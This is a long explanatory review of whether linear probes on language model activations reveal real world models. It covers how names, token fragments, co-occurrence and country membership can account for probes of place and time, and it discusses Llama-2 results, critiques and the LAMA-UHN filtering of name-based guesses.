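# Names, tokens and wording as confounds in language model probes of the world

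## What can a probe pick up besides the fact it is meant to read?

A probe is a small predictive model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to recover some property from a language model's internal activations. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or it may concern the world that the text describes, such as where a city lies, when a person died or whether a sentence is true. Probes for facts about the world are important evidence in the debate over what language models learn, because a probe that places cities on a map seems to show that the model contains a map. But a city's name, the tokens that spell it and the words that usually surround it all correlate with its location, so a probe can succeed by using any of them, even if the model has no map.

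### How a probe works

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token (layer 0), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from other tokens in the text. The vectors at every layer are called activations. Much of the work on this question uses Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, in which each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers.

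Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, separates the original model from the probe. The original model turns an input x into activations f_l(x) at layer l, and its weights stay frozen. The probe g maps those activations to the property z, and researchers train g on a labelled dataset of their own. For places, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran each name through the model, saved the activation at the name's last token, stacked these vectors into a matrix A, and looked for the weights W that minimise

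‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. This method is called ridge regression. The probe predicts the location of a new name by multiplying the name's activation by W, and it is scored on names absent from the training data.

Probing papers often report one of two scores. For numerical targets it is R², which equals 1 − SS_res/SS_tot, where SS_res is the sum of the squared prediction errors and SS_tot is the sum of the squared distances between the targets and their mean. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. For yes-or-no properties the usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Neither score means much without a comparison. Belinkov imagines a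 probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what a simpler predictor would get from the same inputs.

### Four ways to place one city

Novosibirsk lies in southern Siberia, at about 55°N and 83°E. If a probe puts it there, at least four things in the activation could be responsible.

A probe can pick up spelling. Omsk, Tomsk and Irkutsk all end in "-sk", and a probe that had learned only to associate this ending with Russia could locate them roughly. This is a practical concern because tokenizers often split names into fragments. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, splits 97% of the place and person names tested into several tokens, with a median of three. At layer 0, the activation at the last token is therefore nearly always the vector of a final fragment.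 A linear probe on that vector alone reached an R² of 0.50 for latitude and 0.57 for longitude in Pythia-2.8B. The vector reflects more than spelling, since the model learned it from the contexts in which the fragment occurs, but it cannot reflect recognition of the whole name.

Some names nearly give the answer. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of world places included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read from the state's name. But "Iowa" is still in the input, and later layers can carry it to the last token.

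A probe can also pick up which words usually appear near a name. "Novosibirsk" often appears near "Siberia", "Russian" and "ruble", and rarely near "Ohio". A static embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from such co-occurrences, captures this pattern without processing any sentence. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proposes that this helps with geography because how often two place names occur together depends largely on the distance between the places. The paper proves that, in word embedding models, this regularity produces map-like arrangements from which a linear probe can easily recover coordinates, and it finds that the predictions also hold in larger models.

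A probe can also pick up the model's recognition of a particular entity. The model may combine the tokens of a city's name into a code that identifies the city but is unrelated to its longitude. The probe would then learn from its training labels which longitude goes with each code. Such codes seem to exist. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can tell which entity a mention refers to from activations in the early layers, where the entities are almost linearly separable.

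The last possibility is that the probe picks up an actual location code, a single direction in the activations along which all places line up by longitude, including Novosibirsk, Nairobi and Lake Titicaca. A claim about an inner map requires such a code.

The boundaries between these are soft, and Gurnee and Tegmark describe an awkward case in between as an objection to their own result. Suppose that for each country c the model has a direction v_c, nearly at right angles to all the others, that is active when a place is in that country. A probe can then use the weight vector

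w = Σ_c latitude(c) · v_c

and it will put every place at the centre of its country. The result looks like a map, but the geometry sits in the coefficients latitude(c), which the probe took from its training labels. The model contributed only country membership. Replace the one direction per country with one direction per city, and the same formula is a lookup table. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that probes with 4,096 to 8,192 weights per coordinate have room for substantial memorisation.

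### The same problem in sentences

A sentence's wording can confound a probe for a property of the whole sentence, just as a city's name can confound a probe for a fact about the city. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) gives an example from a standard task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Negation words can be more common in the contradictory pairs, in which case a classifier that only detects "not" and "never" does better than chance without comparing the two sentences.

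Careful control sentences reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a 2026 study, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg trained a pain detector on the activations of 25 open-weight models, using sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" and controls about fear, sadness or neutral events. Barenholtz reran the analysis on averages of static word vectors, which discard word order and all other context. The averages separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on held-out sentences. The language models did better, at 0.91 to 1.00, but most of their improvement over chance could come from which words the sentences contain.

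### Why the score cannot settle it

Let E be the entity, Y the property (such as longitude to the nearest degree) and R the activation. H(Y|E) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once E is known. If Y is a settled fact, each entity has only one value of Y, as Novosibirsk has one longitude, so H(Y|E) = 0.

Now suppose that the activation identifies the entity, meaning that some function id exists with id(R) = E. Write I(Y;R) for the mutual information between Y and R, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y. Then

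I(Y;R) ≥ I(Y;id(R)) = I(Y;E) = H(Y) − H(Y|E) = H(Y)

The inequality holds because no computation on R can add information about Y that R lacked. H(Y) is the most information any variable can provide about Y. So the activation contains everything there is to know about the city's longitude, whether or not the model has a location code. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use the same reasoning to show that if one can recover a word from its activation in context, the activation holds at least as much information about a grammatical property as the word does.

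Measuring what an activation adds once the entity is known cannot show whether it encodes where a city is or just which city it is. The information that the activation R adds about the location Y once the city E is known, I(Y;R|E), cannot exceed H(Y|E), which is zero because the city determines the location. Under either hypothesis, an ideal probe would score perfectly on ordinary mentions of cities from its training set, so that score cannot distinguish the two.

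Knowing a word leaves only a little uncertainty about its part of speech. Context has to settle whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, and that a part-of-speech probe with 85% accuracy might owe its success to recognising the words. With a city's location, the name leaves no uncertainty for context to resolve.

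The same problem arises in studies that decode emotion from recordings of brain activity. Each video clip shown to the volunteers has one emotion label, so a network that recognises the clip can give the correct emotion without detecting the emotion itself. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) tests for clip recognition by sorting the clips into artificial groups, each with exactly one clip per emotion. Knowing the emotion doesn't help identify the group, so a probe that can identify it must have information about the clip. This doesn't show whether the emotion classifier relied on that information. Control tasks apply a related idea to language models by attaching arbitrary labels to words.

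### Why splitting by entity helps, and where it stops

An obvious remedy is to test the probe on entities left out of its training data. The table below shows what this achieves for three idealised predictors trained on Omsk and Nashville and tested on Tomsk and Louisville. Longitudes are in degrees east, with negative numbers for west.

| City | Used for | True longitude | Lookup table | Ending rule | Location code |
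|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omsk | training | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Nashville | training | −86.8 | −86.8 | −86.8 | −86.8 |
| Tomsk | test | 85.0 | −6.7 | 73.4 | 85.0 |
| Louisville | test | −85.8 | −6.7 | −86.8 | −85.8 |
| R² on test cities | | | −0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The lookup table stores the answer for each name and gives the training average for any name it lacks. Pimentel and colleagues describe a version for categories, which returns the stored label for a familiar word and the most common label for any other. If the researcher had split the sentences at random, with mentions of all four cities on both sides, the lookup table would have scored a perfect 1. When each city appears on only one side, the table places Tomsk and Louisville at Atlantic longitudes and scores 0, so pure memorisation fails, as it should.

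Keeping the entities in the training and test sets separate takes some care when an item contains more than one name. *Instantiation* (2018) uses a task that pairs individuals with categories. If "George Washington, President of the United States" is a test pair, it removes every pair containing either expression from the training data. For the same reason, Gurnee and Tegmark split songs, films and books by creator, so that no author or artist appears in both the training and test sets.

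The ending rule still scores 0.99 on held-out cities, although it only maps "-sk" to 73.4° east and "-ville" to 86.8° west. Any other clue that several cities share will carry over in the same way, such as a country feature or a tendency to occur near the word "ruble". Barenholtz points out that a random split of entities only tests new items from familiar groups. Holding out a whole country or continent removes many of the shared clues, but it also makes the test harder for a genuine location code, because the probe must extend the code to a region where it had no examples.

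### Decodable, relied on, used

A good score on held-out cities shows that longitude can be decoded from the activations, but not which features the probe relies on or whether the language model uses them.

Even a successful probe supports only a modest conclusion. Shen and colleagues trained two probes on wav2vec2-base, a speech model, and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They do not conclude that speaker identity matters more to the activations, because the two scores have no common scale. A failed probe is even harder to interpret. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning, some of the probes did not train reliably. The paper attributes this to the probes and does not take it as evidence that the information is missing from the model.

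Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may rely on features correlated with the concept it is meant to read, even when they do not improve its accuracy. Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Suppose feature p is the real concept, with values of ±1 for the examples nearest the boundary and ±5 for the rest, and its sign always gives the right label. Feature m is only a correlate, with values of ±1, and it agrees with the label only for the nearest examples. A probe that uses p alone and one that weights p and m equally are both always right, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of √2, about 1.41. Max-margin training will therefore select the mixture over p alone. So even when an activation contains a clean location code, the probe that researchers fit to it may also rely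 on other features.

A probe is trained on the model's activations, not its predictions, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example in which the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, the model's final state equals Z, and the model scores its two candidate answers as 0 and Z − 2. A probe on the final state is always right. But the second answer scores −2 or −1, below the first answer's 0, so the model gives the first answer whatever Z is.

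To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change its activations and watch the output. Belinkov's review describes two early attempts with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations along the gradients of a probe for grammatical number, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues used probes to find and delete properties such as part of speech, and found that a high probe score did not reliably mean a large loss in performance after deletion. Kumar and colleagues show that if the probe used for deletion mixes p and m, some of both will be deleted, so a loss in performance need not mean that the model was using the property under study.

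## What did probes for place and time find in language models?

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2, and both sides of the dispute still argue about their study. Their probes predicted where places are and when people lived with high accuracy. They then ran several checks on whether the geometry came from the model or from the probe. The checks rule out some simple explanations, but the model may still mainly encode which region a place belongs to, with the probe adding the geometry.

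### The datasets and the scores

Gurnee and Tegmark built six lists of names, 186,669 in all, and attached a location or a date to each name.

The world list contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The list includes only places whose articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, as a rough guide to which places a language model should have learned about. The US list adds counties, zip codes and colleges, and drops most duplicate names (there are 31 Washington Counties). The New York City list comes from the city's records of schools, churches, bridges and public housing.

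The first list for time contains up to 350 of the most famous historical figures who died in each decade from 1000 BC to 2000 AD. The second contains songs, films and books released since 1950, and the third contains *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

These lists have biases that a probe could exploit. The world list draws only on English Wikipedia, so it favours English-speaking countries. It also contains far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than anywhere else, and a probe could do well on stations by learning that they tend to be British.

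Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and saved the activation at the name's last token, layer by layer. The ridge regression described earlier has an exact solution:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and the other symbols are as before. They chose the λ that best predicted each training name from all the others. The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table gives R² on names absent from training, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

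| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

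Other researchers have reproduced some of these scores, so the dispute is about what the scores mean. Barenholtz reran the Llama-2-7B probes and got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for historical figures. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports 0.218 for New York City with the same model.

A probe can have a high R² and still make large errors when the targets are widely spread. The deaths in the historical dataset span nearly 2,800 years, and Barenholtz found a median error of 95 years for Llama-2-7B, at an R² of 0.78. For world places, the typical error was about 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude. That is often accurate enough to put a place in the right part of a continent, but not in the right part of a small country.

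The probes did worst on places in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark expected a low score because most of the places are obscure, and they took the improvement in the 70B model as a sign that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of cities. Garg doubts that the scores support this, since a predictor that uses only the spelling of the names does about as well.

### Checks against simpler explanations

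The nonlinear probe in the table, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, tests whether the models store locations in a curved form that a linear probe would partly miss. Across all models and datasets, it beat the linear probe by at most 0.02, and in several cases it did worse. So the information the linear probe reads lies along straight directions in the activations. But this isn't evidence that the models encode location rather than country membership, because a weighted sum of country directions is also linear.

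In a second check, Gurnee and Tegmark varied the text before the name. Asking for the latitude and longitude made little difference, and neither did hinting that the place was in the United States. The model seems to retrieve the information whenever it reads the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score by an amount that surprised them, and writing the name in full capitals lowered it somewhat less. They suspect that capitals interfere with how the model assembles a name from its pieces. If so, the probe depends on the model recognising the name and isn't just reading the last token. But this doesn't show whether a model that recognises "Novosibirsk" retrieves its longitude or only the fact that it is in Russia.

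The third check addressed the possibility that a probe with thousands of weights could memorise its answers. Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations onto their largest principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and trained probes with a hundredth or a thousandth as many weights. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than R². With only a few weights, the probe could put places in roughly the right order but could not yet predict their coordinates accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model represents space and time explicitly and that the probe needs its extra weights to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or years.

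This is good evidence against a list of unrelated country labels, since a probe with a dozen weights can't assign a separate latitude to each of about 200 countries. It is weaker evidence against broad regional features, because directions for "in Europe" or "in East Asia" could also account for much of the variation in the activations and would put places in roughly the right order. Barenholtz found that country membership alone accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations for places in Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B.

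For the remaining checks, Gurnee and Tegmark measured proximity error, the share of the probe's predictions that land closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place does. If 71 out of 1,000 predictions land closer to the real Novosibirsk than the prediction for Novosibirsk, the error is 0.071. Random guessing gives 0.5. With this measure, a 500-kilometre error counts for more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

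The table shows how the error of probes on Llama-2-70B changed when their training data left out a whole type of entity, or a whole block of space or time. The starting values differ between the two tests because the type test skips types that make up most of a dataset.

| Dataset | Error when a type is left out | Block | Error when a block is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.113 → 0.147 | country | 0.071 → 0.164 |
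| US places | 0.173 → 0.203 | state | 0.121 → 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.266 → 0.322 | borough | 0.262 → 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.149 → 0.149 | century | 0.115 → 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.159 → 0.271 | decade | 0.105 → 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.144 → 0.219 | year | 0.182 → 0.200 |

Leaving one type of entity out of the probe's training data tests whether the probe had combined separate latitude directions, such as one for cities and another for lakes. If it had, a probe trained without lakes should fail on them. In most datasets the error grew only moderately. It grew most for songs, films and books, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to the uneven spread of these types over time. So the model seems to use largely the same directions for different kinds of place. A probe that relied on country labels would also pass this test, because a Russian lake and a Russian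 city are both in Russia.

### A map or a list of regions

Leaving whole countries out of training addresses Gurnee and Tegmark's own worry that the probe merely attaches a latitude to each country direction. If the country directions were all at right angles and the probe had no other information to use, a probe trained without Poland would have no weight on the Polish direction. It would place every Polish town at the same default point, along with the towns of any other country left out of training.

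The error for world places more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, but stayed far below 0.5. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, countries missing from the training data tended to lie in the right direction from the average of that data, but at the wrong distance. They took this to mean that the probe had found a real feature of the model but memorised the conversion to human coordinates.

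They call this only "weak evidence", because the model could have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that don't follow country borders. A small calculation shows how such a hierarchy could imitate a map. Suppose that each place activates one direction for its country and one for its wider region, that all these directions are at right angles and equally long, and that latitude is relative to the training average. Three countries in one region lie 40, 50 and 60 degrees south of that average. The probe needs a weight β for the region and a weight α for each country, such that α + β gives the country's latitude. When λ is very small, ridge regression chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights:

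β = (40 + 50 + 60) / (3 + 1) = 37.5

The countries get the remainders, 2.5, 12.5 and 22.5. A fourth country in the region lies 50 degrees south but was absent from training. It has no weight of its own, so the probe places it 37.5 degrees south, in the right direction but not far enough. The model in this example has no coordinates, only labels for countries and regions.

Leaving a century out of the training data barely changed the error for historical figures. But most centuries have training data on both sides, so a probe can succeed by placing someone between the people of the previous century and those of the next. Barenholtz left out five much longer periods in turn. Llama-2-7B's median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, but 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest.

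Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar pattern in commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They defined a time axis from a few early and late days of news. The axis ordered the days in between well but failed on days outside that range. They attribute the ordering to gradual changes in news topics rather than a universal axis of time.

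For places, Barenholtz left one continent at a time out of the probe's training data. On the omitted continents, the Llama-2-7B probe did worse than guessing the average location, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Its median error for Europe was 34 degrees of latitude. A linear location code covering the whole world should have carried over better, but the failure doesn't show that the model lacks one. The probe may have mixed such a code with other features that stopped working on a new continent, as Kumar and colleagues' proof allows.

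Barenholtz also measured how much of the ordinary score country membership could explain. A predictor that was given each place's true country, and always returned that country's average location in the training data, reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are higher than the 0.911 for Llama-2-70B, so the world score can't establish that the model has any information about where places lie within a country.

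The predictions from Llama-2-7B did contain a little information about location within countries, where the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude. The replacement removed all detail within countries, but it also moved places predicted in the wrong country to the right one, which reduced the error by more than the lost detail increased it.

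Two results suggest that country membership is not the whole explanation. Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything a linear map could predict from a place's country. A new probe trained on what remained had an overall R² of about zero, as expected, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's weights probably served mostly to tell countries apart. The second result comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset, where the 70B model scored 0.864 even though every place is in one country. Membership in states or smaller regions could explain some of that score.

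So a list of countries is too simple, but the model may still represent places as nested regions. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture something similar. They suspect that the model represents each place as a combination of nearby reference points on a mesh with several levels of detail, and that models can use these points to represent absolute position. The disagreement is then over whether the model or the probe arranges the regions. Llama-2 may already place the features for France and Spain close together and the feature for Japan far away, or much of that arrangement may come from the probe's labels. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest examining copies of a model saved during training to see whether separate region features become organised into a coherent geometry.

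### Space neurons and time neurons

Because the probes learned from true coordinates, Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for evidence that didn't depend on a trained probe. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found several whose response varied with the true location or date of the entity. These "space neurons" and "time neurons" responded to all the types of entity in the datasets. The response of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

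The neurons that correlate with location are good evidence against the objection that the probe, rather than the model, produced the result. Meta trained them only to help predict the next token, not to represent longitude. But Gurnee and Tegmark used the probes to pick these neurons out of a very large number, and a correlation with location doesn't show what a neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to tropical climates would correlate with latitude, and one that responds to Europe would correlate with position on the map.

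Their ablation results fit that reading. They fixed one neuron's activity at zero and listed the ten passages where Llama-2-7B's next-token prediction worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten were about climate or temperature, and in several the correct continuation was the code for a tropical climate type. For another, the correct next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. These neurons affect the model's output, as does the layer-19 time neuron, which can change the decade the model gives for a work. But the passages fit neurons for "tropical" and "European" at least as well as neurons for coordinates.

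Gurnee and Tegmark nonetheless treat the neurons as very strong evidence that Llama-2 learned features for space and time and relies on them. That seems fair if being in Europe counts as a spatial feature, but the neurons don't establish that the model has a map.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded while the paper was still spreading on social media. He had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with the conclusion. In his view, activations that correlate with location don't amount to a model of location. People mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so a system that only tracks word use will group those cities correctly. He also pointed out that the published map puts dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic, a mistake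 he thinks no sensible person would make.

The probe itself may have misplaced the cities, in which case the errors are weak evidence of where Llama-2 places them. When an activation gives a regression little usable information, the prediction tends towards the average of the training data. For a North American city, that average lies to the east, so an uncertain prediction ends up in the sea.

Marcus relays a more useful challenge from his co-author Ernest Davis, a computer scientist. Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between a misplaced city and a correctly placed one. If the answer matched the wrong position, the model would be using the map that the probe found. Davis would bet at "very long odds" that the model doesn't use it. The test works only if the error is in the model's map rather than the probe, because a model that used an accurate map would also give the right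 distance. But Davis is right that a claim about a world model needs evidence that the language model uses it.

Gurnee and Tegmark mostly agree on that point. They write that high accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses what the probe reads, and that they "conjecture, but do not show" that these features underlie a larger causal model used for inference and prediction. They add that the extent and structure of the representations remain unclear. In the abstract, they go further and take the results to support the view that language models learn "literal world models". The 2024 conference version, as Barenholtz quotes it, has the milder phrase "the basic ingredients of a world model". Marcus's objection is strong against the abstract but much weaker against the detailed claims.

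Marcus also complained that the finding was old, because researchers had recovered geography from text in 2009 and 2017 with simpler methods. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work from both years and reply that earlier studies covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Neither side had tried the simpler methods on the new datasets. Barenholtz later did, using static embeddings, and recovered about half the variance in coordinates.

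Davis also complained that the map shows longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, although longitude wraps around. That line comes from the labels Gurnee and Tegmark gave the probe, so it isn't evidence about the model. Feuerstein and colleagues looked for a wrap-around in one of Google's embedding models by ordering cities from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. If the model stored longitude as a single straight line, an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would put Los Angeles beyond Manhattan. Their recovered order had a correlation of 0.93 with the true order, which suggests something other than a single line. But their inputs included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the model could have got much of the order from country names.

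### Evidence from newer models

Much of the later work on these datasets uses Llama-2-7B, the smallest version of a model from 2023. Barenholtz and Garg both ran their probes on it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) also uses it, with 17,381 of the US places and 29,503 of the songs, films and books. The paper fits flexible curves and surfaces to find which functions of place or time a linear probe can read, rather than probing for latitude and longitude. This is closer to Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that researchers should look for the model's own coordinates. Barenholtz cautions that larger models may encode more than a coarse sorting by country and may generalise better to continents they haven't seen.

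Studies of models other than Llama-2 tend to address a different question. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks location information layer by layer in models tuned to work out where a described place is. It uses a nonlinear probe to measure how much location information is available in any form, so a high score wouldn't show that the model has a linear map. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) report linear codes for the positions of objects in synthetic text, along with interventions that test whether the model uses them. They study how objects are arranged in a described scene, not remembered facts about named places.

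The closest work on more recent systems is by Feuerstein and colleagues, who had access only to the embedding models' final vectors. They chose pairs of places at opposite extremes, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and ranked other places along the resulting axis. With two pairs and place names alone, the rankings from Google's text-embedding-004 correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. Two pairs contain too little information to locate every country, so the geometry must come largely from the embeddings. It is less clear what the embeddings contain, because a place can score as northern just by sharing Arctic associations with the northern examples. The places were also mostly famous sites, and the method put the Statue of Liberty well away from New York. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the cause may be its many replicas or the common words "statue"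 and "liberty" in its name.

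## How much can be guessed from the spelling of a name?

Many names contain clues to a place or date, though "Statue of Liberty" gives little hint of where the statue stands. "University of Iowa" includes the state, and a surname ending in "-ovich" suggests Russia, Serbia or another Slavic-speaking country. First names go in and out of fashion, so they hint at when someone was born. "Stephen King's It" names an author whose career limits the possible dates. A probe could use any of these clues even if the language model had never encountered the entity.

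### From a name to a guess

Bayes' rule shows how much a single first name can reveal. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of the actors on a list are French, and that the first name Jean belongs to 4% of the French actors but only 0.2% of the others. The probability that an actor named Jean is French is then

P(French | Jean) = (0.10 × 0.04) / (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.002) ≈ 0.69

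The first name Jean has raised the probability that the actor is French from 10% to 69%. If the surname Marais is ten times as common among French actors as among other actors, and first names and surnames are independent within each group, the probability for Jean Marais rises to 96%. The same calculation can mislead. Suppose that Daniel is equally common in both groups and that Ceccaldi is a tenth as common among French actors as among other actors. The probability that Daniel Ceccaldi is French then drops to about 1%, although the real Ceccaldi was a French actor.

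*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) tested how much can be guessed from real spellings, using 75,345 names of people from 99 countries, written in Roman letters. One classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), received only the sequences of one to four characters in each name. Inoshita also tried six ways of prompting GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's best score on each task.

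| Task | SVM on character sequences | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 99 nationalities | 48.1% | 77.6% |
| 14 regions | 68.2% | 75.1% |
| 6 continents | 76.7% | 85.4% |

Random guessing would get about 1% of the nationalities right, and always answering "Europe" would get about 34% of the continents right. So a lot can be guessed from spelling alone, particularly about continents. This matters for the world probes because a predictor can have a high R² for latitude and longitude just by getting the broad region right.

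GPT-4.1-mini's lead over the SVM is much smaller for regions than for nationalities. But its score for regions is oddly low, since anyone who knows a person's nationality should also know the region. The model probably assigned some countries to different regions than Inoshita did. If so, the table understates its lead.

Inoshita attributes that lead to knowledge of the world acquired in training. This could include knowledge of the people named, since the names appear to come from Wikipedia, judging by the description of the source dataset in *NameBERT* (2026). *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) used the names of ordinary voters in Florida and North Carolina, so recognition is a less likely explanation for its results. Language models inferred the voters' self-reported race with up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a standard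 Bayesian method that combines surname and neighbourhood.

A language model could also answer a question about one person from what it has learned about a famous namesake. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) predicts nationality from a model's associations with a name.

### Removing the helpful names

Researchers found this problem before anyone probed Llama-2 for maps. In 2019, the standard test of a language model's factual knowledge was LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned by filling in missing words, did so well that LAMA's creators suggested such models might replace databases of facts.

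Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (*E-BERT*, 2019) suspected that BERT often guessed from the name. BERT correctly answered "French" for Jean Marais, but for other French-speaking actors it answered "Italian" (Daniel Ceccaldi), "Albanian" (Orane Demazis) and "English" (Annick Alane). Poerner et al. applied two filters to make a harder version of the test, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names").

The string-match filter deletes a question if the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Apple Watch is produced by Apple". It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

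The person-name filter applies to questions about nationality, language and places of birth and death. It splits the name into words and has BERT complete a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". It deletes the original question if its correct answer is among BERT's top three completions for either part of the name. This removed 58% of the questions about native language. Together, the filters cut the test by 19%, from 39,566 questions to 32,037.

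The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over the types of question.

| Model | Original LAMA | After string-match filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| ERNIE | 30.4 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| KnowBert | 31.7 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| K-Adapter | 27.6 | – | 21.7 |
| E-BERT-concat, base | 36.2 | 32.6 | 31.1 |
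| E-BERT-concat, large | 34.2 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
| E-BERT-replace, base | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| E-BERT-replace, large | 28.5 | 28.6 | 27.8 |

BERT-base lost almost a third of its score when these questions were deleted. E-BERT-replace, a variant that feeds BERT a vector for the entity in place of the spelled-out name, lost only about one point, which counts against the explanation that the deleted questions were simply easier. E-BERT-concat, which supplies both the vector and the name, lost about five points.

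The averages understate how much names helped on questions about people, because the person-name filter affects only seven of the 44 question types. On native language, filtering reduced BERT-base's accuracy from 72.2% to 45.8%. Based on the number of questions before and after filtering, its accuracy on the deleted ones must have been about 92%. BERT still answered nearly half of the remaining questions correctly, even though it didn't associate those names with the right language, so it either knew some of these facts or used clues that the filter missed.

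Bayes' rule combines the evidence from the name with a prior, which is how common each answer is regardless of the name. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed that the prior can also inflate a score. They built a second test with the same types of question as LAMA, but made each possible answer equally frequent. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.36% to 16.47%. For each type of question, the model gave its most common answer to an average of 31% of the questions in LAMA and 27% in the new test, even though no answer in the new test was correct for more than about 2% of questions.

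The answers came largely from the wording of the question. When Cao and colleagues hid the subject, leaving something like "___ was born in ___", the distribution of answers stayed similar. Its correlation with the original distribution exceeded 0.6 for more than half the types of question. They also found that on LAMA, prompting for where someone worked with "was born in" gave 40.25% correct answers, compared with 11.01% for "used to work in".

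A prior alone can't inflate the R² of a place or date probe, because always predicting the average gives an R² of zero. But the probe can still combine a prior with clues from the name.

### Changing the name and keeping the facts

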